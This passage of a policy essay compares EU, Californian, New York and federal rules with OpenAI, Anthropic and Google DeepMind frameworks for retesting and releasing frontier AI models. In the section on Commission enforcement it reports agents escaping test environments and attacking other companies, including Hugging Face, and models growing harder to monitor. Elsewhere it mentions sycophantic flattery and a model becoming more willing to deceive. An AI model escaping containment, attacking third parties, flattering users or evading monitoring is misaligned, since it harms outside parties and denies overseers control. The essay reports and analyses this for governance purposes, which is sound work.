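A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A browsing tool that let a chat model assemble dangerous information from several websites would probably trigger these requirements. Even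 if the Code had existed in April 2025, that month's sycophantic GPT-4o update might not have triggered them unless OpenAI had treated flattery as a form of harmful manipulation.

Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

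### Time and outside evaluators

Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, and it does not require the team to spend those days on the final version. The suggested period applies to outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff, so METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were half of it.

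Outside evaluators must normally take part in the assessment. The developer may go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer", or if the developer found no qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This rule is sensible because the lack of an outside test then counts against the release.

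After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections cover only versions on the market and their less restricted counterparts, so they may not help an evaluator who wants to publish a comparison with an earlier checkpoint.

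### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid some of these duties by comparing a new model with one that it has already assessed, called a safe reference model. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report.
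2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it also meets three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
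2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Small gains in ability don't count if they don't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it skipped.

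Under the exemption, the developer does not have to arrange outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary. If the exemption applies to every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The developer must still justify the comparison in its model report.

The benchmark condition is stricter than it looks. If two models are equally able and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten independent benchmarks, the probability that the new model never scores higher is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Almost no model could therefore qualify without a margin of error. But on a benchmark of 300 questions where both models get half right, chance produces a gap of four percentage points or more about a third of the time. A margin wide enough to allow for this isn't obviously negligible, and it could hide a real improvement.

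The condition about known differences is weaker. It covers differences in behaviour, but a developer that has run few alignment tests on the new model may not know of any. The developer should therefore rerun those tests before claiming that the new model is no worse.

This rule also gives little help to a developer that wants to treat its final model as equivalent to an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint that never went on sale can be a reference only if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. Otherwise the developer must rely on the more general rule about earlier results that are "still appropriate".

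### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

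The burden of proof shifts partly to the Commission when it wants to intervene. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A weak justification from the developer may break the rules, but the Commission needs its own evidence to use this power. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the developer can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

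The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

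On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen mentioned investigations as a possible next step, but the Commission had not announced any order to restrict or withdraw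 a model.

The law may not clearly cover these incidents. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion might apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in a test. However, Article 55 explicitly includes risks that arise from a model's development.

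The European Commission doesn't want to depend entirely on what developers tell it. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, the Commission will find it harder to challenge what developers report about their own tests.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to large developers of frontier models, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state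 summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show that the model is safe, or to test the version it releases. The developer also decides what "substantially modified" means, since its framework has to explain how it makes that judgement. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking the published framework. A developer that honestly reported a 5% chance that its model was unsafe could still release it if its own framework allowed it.

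California had considered a stricter rule in SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar ban, but the state's governor negotiated changes that removed it and brought the act much closer to SB 53. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on published frameworks and prompt incident reports.

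The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a model for New York and for Illinois's SB 315. Under this model, companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies get ways to check it. SB 53 is therefore partly a way to collect evidence for later laws.

California's two laws of autumn 2026, SB 813 (standards for verification organisations) and AB 1405 (the register), regulate outside evaluators. They could make outside evidence more trustworthy, but they don't set a standard for models. Newsom's request for advice on whether to require embedded evaluators suggests that neither law already requires them.

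### The White House accord and federal proposals

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its terms concern how a company runs itself, so a company could meet them without showing that any given model is safe. An auditor could still help by checking whether the company follows its own rules.

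Proposals now before Congress and the public go further. Anthropic's draft bill of October and Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November would both let the government block some releases, but only Amodei's would make missing evidence a reason to block one. Neither has become law, so American developers have no federal duty of this kind.

### OpenAI's framework compared with the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal ones. OpenAI assigns a model to tiers of risk and deploys it only if the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company promises to record what conditions would invalidate its justification.

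OpenAI's promises about updates are weaker than the Code's requirements in several places.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month check | Update the report on the most capable models unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially changed" |
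| Lighter tests | Run them at trigger points throughout the model's life | "May from time to time" run them |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | "May" take part |
| Harmful manipulation | Measurable tiers of risk | No tiers yet, because the approach is "exploratory" |

The row on unchanged models matters most for retesting. If further training did not change a model's skills but made it more willing to deceive people, the Code's exception would not apply, while OpenAI's might. OpenAI's framework is a public summary, so the company may do more in practice than it promises. OpenAI also considers monitoring after release a better way to address manipulation than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns that develop over months, but the Code still requires tiers for manipulation.

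The framework requires a set of automated tests before deployment, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to testing the exact weights it releases. It lists the release of an updated model among the events that may lead to a lighter test. OpenAI's leaders decide on releases, as under the Preparedness Framework, but for the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the older triggers

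Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its current form since February 2026, centres on risk reports that cover the company's models together and appear every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the model changes the risk assessment. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on earlier results, as it did when it argued that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

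The revision also changed what happens when the evidence falls short. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A rival's progress can therefore affect whether Anthropic pauses, even though it doesn't make Anthropic's model any safer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company plans to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model whose capabilities seem to have increased exceptionally. When a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case before external launch, and its own governance bodies decide whether the risk is acceptable. For some dangers, it does the same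 before large-scale internal use.

Earlier versions of these policies set numerical triggers for new tests. Most used effective compute, the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold rise, with a further check every three months. In 2024 Anthropic changed the trigger to a fourfold rise or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

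All three companies have since replaced these multiples with regular reports, tests of each major release or judgements about whether a model has changed significantly. This makes some technical sense, because a better interface can make a model much more capable without extra training. But a number set in advance limited a developer's freedom to decide later that a change was too small to matter. A policy could keep that advantage by using a numerical trigger as a minimum and relying on judgement for changes that don't reach it.

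### The rules compared

| Rule | What the developer must show | Standard for release | Version concerned | If the developer doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Systemic risks are acceptable | The developer's own criteria, plus a safety margin | Relevant versions, including the most advanced and least restricted | It must not proceed; the Commission can fine it or seek withdrawal |
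| California's SB 53 | What it assessed and found | None beyond its own framework | Each new or substantially modified model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | State penalties |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside audit | None | None in particular | No legal penalty |
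| OpenAI | Remaining risk is acceptable | The company's judgement | Models for deployment, and some internal ones | It adds safeguards or doesn't deploy |
| Anthropic | The risks from its models and how it manages them | The company's judgement | All covered models, with updates for much stronger ones | It may pause, depending partly on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Risk at a critical level is acceptable | The company's judgement | Its most powerful models | It doesn't launch |

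None of these rules sets a minimum probability that the model is safe, and none clearly requires every important test to be run on the final weights.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. Ziosi writes that early rules may lock in ineffective methods, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. In the meantime, disclosure produces evidence and lets outsiders compare companies, and a false statement can lead to a penalty. A small state agency can also check whether a report exists much more easily than judge a 200-page safety case.

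The main weakness of disclosure is that it helps only people who can act on it. A customer who reads that a model may help terrorists can choose another model, but that doesn't protect the terrorists' victims. California regulators could read the same report, but they would have no power under SB 53 to stop the release.

A developer also can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. The Commission has had this problem with runaway agents, because the companies didn't always know about the incidents they were supposed to report.

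But a required standard is of limited use if the developer sets it and judges whether it has been met. Three European organisations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, made a similar point about the EU in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market.

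Virkkunen said that if a company calls its system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch. Applied literally, this standard would leave a developer that reported a danger and then controlled it well worse off than one that never looked for it. The standard has to apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, and someone other than the developer has to be able to check that risk.

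Requiring disclosure is reasonable for models well below the dangerous levels, where a mistake would do limited harm and the evidence would help regulators write better rules. It is too weak for models that a developer places at or near its own highest risk tiers. For those, the EU's approach is better because it requires the developer not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, though it still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.
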